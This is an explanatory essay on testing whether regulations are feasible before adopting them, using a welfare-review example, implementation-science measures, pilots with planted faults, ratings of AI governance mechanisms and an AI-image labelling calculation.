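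It is easy to underestimate how much staff time reviews take. An office that rejects 200 claims a day and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one needs 50 hours of work a day, or more than six full-time caseworkers. If it can afford only two, they have less than five minutes per case. The lawmaker then has to provide more money, limit reviews to the claims most likely to be wrong, or accept that the reviews will be superficial.

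Incentives and authority need separate questions. A caseworker with plenty of time may still confirm every rejection if managers judge the office by how fast it closes cases. Interviewing the people who would do the reviews, as well as their managers, helps because managers may describe the work as they imagine it rather than as it is done.

### How small doubts add up

The lawmaker also needs to know how often the whole chain would work. Pressman and Wildavsky made the best-known calculation of this kind for a federal programme in Oakland, which aimed to create jobs for minority workers by building an aircraft hangar and a terminal for a private company to lease. *The EDA in Oakland* notes that money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

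Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the project needed. If each has the same chance $p$ of success and they are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{70}$$

If each agreement is 99% likely, the project has about a 50% chance of securing them all. If each is 95% likely, that chance is about 3%, and the chance of having secured every agreement so far drops below 50% at the fourteenth.

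Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that this is too pessimistic, because people try again after a refusal, combine several agreements into one and build momentum. These tactics can change the result enormously:

| Tactic, if each agreement is 95% likely | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each of 70 agreements | 0.95⁷⁰ | 3% |
| A second, independent attempt at each | 0.9975⁷⁰ | 84% |
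| Ten packages of seven agreements, each package 95% likely | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Ten agreements at 95%, after which the other 60 are 99.9% likely because people want to join a success | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.999⁶⁰ | 56% |

The table is illustrative, and each tactic can fail. Someone who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again, so the outcome of a second attempt is rarely independent of the first. A package can also be harder to agree on than a single item, because one objection blocks all seven items.

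Alexander found no empirical basis for the original percentages and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, although Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic makes every dependence look like a risk. His suggestion is plausible because two companies that need each other's business have a reason to keep their agreements.

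The count of agreements is therefore more useful than the final percentage, because the lawmaker can use it to see where to remove a step or add a second chance. In the welfare example, if a caseworker wrongly confirms a rejection, nobody looks at the case again unless the claimant appeals. A second caseworker could re-examine some of the confirmed rejections to catch such mistakes.

### Measures from implementation science

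*Implementation science* studies how to get practices that work in trials into routine use, mostly in health care. In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight *implementation outcomes*, which measure how well an organisation has introduced a practice. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* explains that Proctor's group separated these from the results for services and patients. The eight outcomes translate into questions about the welfare rule:

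| Outcome | Question about the welfare rule |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | Do caseworkers find the reviews agreeable, or at least worthwhile? |
| Appropriateness | Does a review of the file suit the kind of mistake the software makes? |
| Feasibility | Can the office do the reviews with its staff and money? |
| Adoption | How many offices start doing them? |
| Fidelity | Do caseworkers read the file before they confirm a rejection? |
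| Cost | What does each review cost? |
| Penetration | What share of rejected claims gets a review? |
| Sustainability | Do the reviews continue after the first year? |

An office could do well on all eight and still help nobody. If the file lacks the document that would prove a claimant eligible, even a careful caseworker will confirm the wrong decision. A pilot therefore has to measure both how effectively an organisation introduces a practice and how effective the practice then is, a distinction that *Predicting implementation from organizational readiness for change* also makes.

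Proctor's list provides categories but no way to measure them. About a decade later, *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings* still described a "glaring gap" in the ability to evaluate implementation with sound measures.

The Feasibility of Intervention Measure is a free questionnaire that takes a minute or two to complete. People rate on a five-point scale whether a practice seems implementable, possible, doable and easy to use. Weiner, Lewis and colleagues developed it in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (2017).

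Weiner and colleagues tested it in three studies. First, 36 implementation researchers and 27 mental health professionals sorted 31 candidate statements by what they thought each one measured. Next, 326 mental health counsellors read about a therapist considering a new practice and rated how feasible the therapist seemed to find it. The descriptions varied in the practice's complexity, the therapist's resources and other details, and these differences explained about 42% of the variation in feasibility scores. In the third study, 95 counsellors rated the same description again, typically seven weeks later, and gave similar answers.

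The questionnaire therefore measures a perception of feasibility fairly reliably. But the counsellors were judging a fictional therapist's views and did not have to introduce anything themselves. Weiner and colleagues wrote that it was "yet to be determined" whether the scores predict what organisations later do. *Implementation of Lost & Found*, a later study of a programme to bring patients back into HIV care, said that work to determine this was still under way. According to *Blurring the lines*, more than 600 publications had cited the questionnaire and its two companion measures by April 2024. There was still no conventional score above which an organisation should go ahead.

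A lawmaker should therefore not adopt a rule just because companies gave it an average of four out of five. But the questionnaire can help locate a problem, especially if people rate each part of the work separately. The HIV study asked nurses separately about identifying patients who had dropped out of care and about contacting them, once before the programme began and five times in its first year. If caseworkers rate reading the file as feasible but getting a supervisor's approval as infeasible, the lawmaker knows which step to examine.

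### Whether an organisation is ready

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) defines organisational readiness as the shared resolve of an organisation's members to make a change and their shared belief that together they can. *Measuring organisational readiness for patient engagement (MORE)* turns the theory's three influences on that belief into plain questions: does the organisation know what the change will take, does it have the resources, and can it make the change in its current situation?

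These are good interview questions, and separating resolve from belief is useful because two offices with the same average readiness score could need different help. An office that wants to review rejections but doubts its ability may need training and staff. One that could easily do the reviews but sees no point in them needs a reason, such as a penalty or evidence that the software makes serious mistakes.

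The evidence that readiness scores predict success is weak. Weiner himself wrote in 2009 that the scientific basis for advice on creating readiness was limited. An earlier review by his group had examined 43 instruments for measuring readiness, and only seven had been systematically checked for validity and reliability, according to *Measuring organizational readiness for knowledge translation in chronic care*. The group's review cited only four studies on whether readiness scores predict results for organisations. *The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores*, a study of clinics introducing hepatitis services, notes that all four measured readiness and results at the same time. This is a serious flaw, because staff who have successfully made a change will probably say that they were ready for it.

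Weiner's theory later led to a short questionnaire. *Organizational readiness for implementing change* tested the questionnaire mainly with expert ratings and a laboratory simulation, then with a small field study. In 2017, Mettert, Dorsey and colleagues wrote in *Foreseeing the future* that few implementation measures had yet been shown to predict later results.

*Readiness to Change Over Time* suggests that an accurate readiness score could be used to predict whether a change will succeed or to diagnose what an organisation lacks. Diagnosis is the safer use for regulation. The organisations in these studies mostly had little reason to give false answers, but a company would have a strong reason if it could avoid an expensive rule by calling itself unready. An anonymous survey of the employees who would do the work is harder to manipulate, and the regulator should compare the answers with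 staffing records and observed practice.

### When the technology is ready but its users may not be

AI researchers also rate feasibility, but usually mean something narrower. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses 20 ways of governing AI models while people are using them, such as filtering outputs, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, or cutting off access. The ratings have four levels:

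| Rating | Meaning | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The idea exists only on paper | 1 |

Ansari rated the mechanisms using documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A second researcher independently re-rated seven of the mechanisms, matching Ansari's ratings on five and differing by one level on the other two.

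The 15 mechanisms rated deployable should reassure a lawmaker who worries that the technology does not exist. But the rating does not measure whether a hospital or small business could use a mechanism properly, and Ansari states that it covers the availability of the technology, not the completeness of the safeguard. Isolated environments for AI agents, for instance, are rated currently deployable. OpenAI provides one as a product, but the other three providers mostly publish guidance for customers to build their own. A bank's engineers could probably do that, while a charity with one part-time technician might leave the agent on an ordinary computer.

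Providers also offer the same mechanism, such as output filtering, in different forms. Amazon sells a layer that customers configure, OpenAI offers a separate free service that customers must call, Google provides adjustable categories and thresholds, and Anthropic applies its own filters. A rule requiring "output filtering" would create some work for customers of the first three, but might create almost none for Anthropic's. Before adopting such a rule, a lawmaker would need to find out how often customers use these tools and how well they configure them.

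Ansari's analysis is more helpful on authority. The same mechanism can be effective for one actor and useless to another. Cloud platforms directly control 10 of the 20 mechanisms, more than any other actor in the comparison, because they run the systems through which customers reach the models. Lawmakers can use such an analysis to place a duty on an organisation able to carry it out. The analysis also shows which users a rule would miss, since no cloud platform can control a model running on someone's own computer.

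The ratings depend heavily on whom the safeguard has to stop. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to avoid control. An assessment should therefore include someone who tries to get around the safeguard, because one that recruits only cooperative companies would miss this difference.

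### Piloting the chain and testing the regulator

A pilot can replace many of the estimates with measurements. *Guidance for conducting feasibility and pilot studies for implementation trials* cites a suggested minimum set of five measures: adoption, reach, dose, fidelity and sustainability. In the welfare example, reach is the share of rejected claimants whose cases get a review, and dose could be the number of minutes a caseworker spends on each review. The guidance also recommends checking whether the places and staff that adopt a practice are representative.

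In a pilot, a representative sample matters more than a large one. The regulator should pick participants at random from a list of all the organisations the rule would cover, and give them only the help that the rule would provide. If an office has a full-time coordinator during the pilot but loses them when the rule begins, the pilot will overstate how well the office can comply. Refusals to take part are also informative, because the organisations that refuse may be the least able to comply.

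The size of a pilot determines how precisely it can estimate compliance. If half of a random sample of 30 organisations comply, the true rate in a large sector could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. With 100 organisations, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Even if all 30 comply, up to about one in ten organisations in the sector could still be failing to comply.

To measure the final effect, researchers could take 100 old claims that experts know the software wrongly rejected and add them to the caseworkers' queue. The claimants already have their money, so nobody is harmed if a caseworker misses one. If caseworkers correct 60 of the claims but the payments office acts on only 45 of those corrections, the pilot's success rate is 45%. A report on completed reviews would not show that the payments office failed to act on the other 15.

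The same method can test the regulator. Researchers can arrange for 20 organisations to have a known fault and count how many the regulator finds through its ordinary inspections and complaints. New York City's complaint hotline would have failed such a test if the city had run one before requiring employers to publish audits.

The detection rate also affects whether companies comply. A company that saves $200,000 a year by ignoring a rule and faces a fine of $500,000 has a financial reason to comply only if its chance of getting caught is above 40%. If inspectors find a quarter of violations, the expected fine is $125,000, and ignoring the rule is cheaper. Many companies comply anyway out of professional pride or concern for their reputation, but lawmakers should not rely on these motives for the companies most likely to cause harm.

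After the pilot, the lawmaker can choose among four options:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary organisations achieve the effect, and the regulator finds most planted faults | Require the safeguard |
| Some organisations succeed, while others lack money, staff or a standard that they could have by a known date | Stage it, with interim duties for the rest |
| One step keeps failing, but software or another organisation could do it more reliably | Redesign it |
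| The effect would be too small even if every step worked as well as it does in the best organisation | Drop it and try something else |

The lawmaker should define "too small" before the pilot starts, because it is tempting to lower the standard after seeing the results.

### A worked example on marked images

Consider a rule that requires image generators to mark their output, with no duty on anyone else. The intended final effect is that people who see an AI-made picture know that AI made it. The generator has to add the mark, the platform has to read it and show a label, and the viewer has to notice and understand the label. For pictures from generators that already add marks, the share of viewers who end up informed is

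$$P(\text{informed}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{mark}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{label})$$

In Indicator's March 2026 audit, the worst platform labelled 14% of such content and the best labelled 67%. Nobody seems to have measured how many viewers notice these labels in an ordinary feed, so assume that half do. The rule would then inform about 7% of viewers on the worst platform and 34% on the best. Two additional duties could raise these figures:

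| Duty | Viewers informed on the worst platform | Viewers informed on the best platform |
|---|---|---|
| Marking only | 7% | 34% |
| Platforms also label 95% of marked images | 48% | 48% |
| Labels also become clearer, so that 80% of viewers notice them | 11% | 54% |
| Both additional duties | 76% | 76% |

On the worst platform, a labelling duty would add about 41 percentage points, while a clearer label would add four. On the best platform, the clearer label would add more. Under these assumptions, a labelling duty is the better choice wherever a platform currently labels less than about 59% of marked images. Three of the five platforms in the audit, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, were below that level.

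A 95% target is ambitious but plausible, because three of the platforms already labelled everything from OpenAI. To prevent the mismatches that IPTC described, the duty would need to specify which formats platforms must read and require generators to share their watermark detectors.

Making the marking rule stricter would help less. If 30% of the AI-made pictures on a platform come from generators that add no mark, marking informs only 5% of viewers on the worst platform and 23% on the best. Forcing all those generators to comply would raise these figures to 7% and 34%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because deceivers can keep using models that add no mark. Marking is still necessary because platforms rely on it to identify AI-made pictures.

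The weakest assumption in the calculation is that half of viewers notice a label. If only 20% do, then marking alone informs between 3% and 13% of viewers, and making labels clearer becomes much more urgent. Researchers could measure the share cheaply by showing a few hundred people a realistic feed and asking them afterwards which pictures AI had made. A control group should see the same pictures without labels, since some people will recognise AI images anyway. The feed should also include unlabelled AI pictures, because labelling some may lead people to trust the rest more.

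These figures support adding a platform duty to the marking rule, and it would be sensible to phase it in. Platforms could start with the common metadata formats, which they can already read, and add each watermark once its owner provides a reliable detector. Indicator's audit could be repeated in spring 2027 with accounts in California, where platforms will by then have a labelling duty, and in the EU, where Article 50 gives them none. Comparing the results would provide some evidence of what the extra duty achieves.

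### When companies say that a rule is infeasible

Companies may use feasibility assessments to avoid regulation. They know their costs better than the regulator does, and they benefit if the regulator believes a safeguard is impossible. American carmakers' warnings about pollution limits show why lawmakers should not simply accept such claims.

A company that calls a rule infeasible should have to name the step it cannot carry out, and say what it has tried and what it would need. If another company already carries out that step, the claim becomes an argument about cost, which outsiders can examine. If no other company does, an independent team could try it, with access to the company's systems under a confidentiality agreement.

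The same independent team should run the pilot. Companies should give the team access and staff time, but should not choose the sites or decide whether to publish the results. Companies would still have some influence, because a company can assign its least capable staff to a pilot it hopes will fail. Testing several companies at once makes this riskier for the company, since a single good result from a competitor would expose it.

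Companies are sometimes right, however, that they cannot comply. A small firm may depend on a supplier that refuses to provide the information the rule requires, and fining the firm would not change that. A regulator that has listed the handovers can recognise this and put the duty on the supplier.

### Whether assessment takes too long

An assessment delays protection, and people may suffer harm in the meantime. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how confident the lawmaker is in the rule and how soon someone would notice if it failed.

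Suppose a rule would prevent 1,000 harmful incidents a year if it worked. Assessing it first would delay it by six months but would find and correct any fault. Without an assessment, the rule would start immediately, but there is a 40% chance that it would achieve nothing until lawmakers repaired it.

| | Expected incidents prevented in three years |
|---|---|
| Assess first | 2,500 |
| Start at once, with any failure repaired after three years | 1,800 |
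| Start at once, with any failure repaired after one year | 2,600 |

If a failure would last three years, the assessment is worthwhile unless the lawmaker is more than 83% sure that the rule will work. If someone would find and repair the failure within a year, the lawmaker needs to be only 50% sure to justify starting at once. The calculation overstates the value of assessment, because a real pilot will miss some faults. But it shows that a lawmaker can reasonably act quickly when the regulator has good measurements from the first day.

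Much of the work can also happen while the legislature debates the rule. Listing the actors and handovers takes a few people some weeks, and Indicator's audits show that a small newsroom can measure an important step. A long pilot makes most sense when the rule would be expensive or hard to reverse.

Legislators can limit the delay by fixing the start date in the law and letting the assessment change only the details. Ansari mentions O'Keefe and Frazier's alternative, "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once automation has made compliance cheap enough. This would protect small firms from heavy costs, but it would give companies a reason to stall, as would the European Commission's proposed flexible start date. The law should therefore also set a final date.

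### Capacity that appears only after a rule

A more fundamental objection is that an assessment measures what organisations can do today, which a rule may change. Companies hire specialists and buy tools when they have to, and suppliers develop products once they have customers. *Managers' perceptions of organizational readiness for change within disability healthcare*, a Swedish study, also concluded that readiness can shift as circumstances change. A low score before a rule exists may only mean that organisations have had no reason to prepare.

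The lawmaker should therefore ask what each organisation could do by the deadline if it had a strong reason to try. A penalty would probably remove some obstacles, such as a platform's decision to assign its engineers to other projects. But it would not give a caseworker more hours unless the office also got more money, and it would not make an unreliable detector accurate. The Oakland project had money and goodwill from the beginning and still stalled.

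When future capacity is uncertain, a lawmaker can require a result and let companies work out how to achieve it. For example, the law could require each large platform to label at least 90% of AI images that carry a standard mark. The regulator would upload test images from ordinary accounts each month and publish the results.

Such a duty has to allow for chance. If the regulator uploads 300 images and fines any platform that labels fewer than 86% of them, a platform that actually labels 90% of such images would be wrongly fined in about 1% of tests, and one that labels 80% would escape a fine in less than 1%. The test accounts need to look like real users' accounts, or a platform could recognise them and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how they ran.

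A results duty works less well for small organisations. A welfare office that wrongly rejects three people a month could miss its target because of one difficult case, and it might respond by approving doubtful claims. The lawmaker may have to require and fund the review itself for such an office. The regulator could then check the work by adding a few old cases with known answers.
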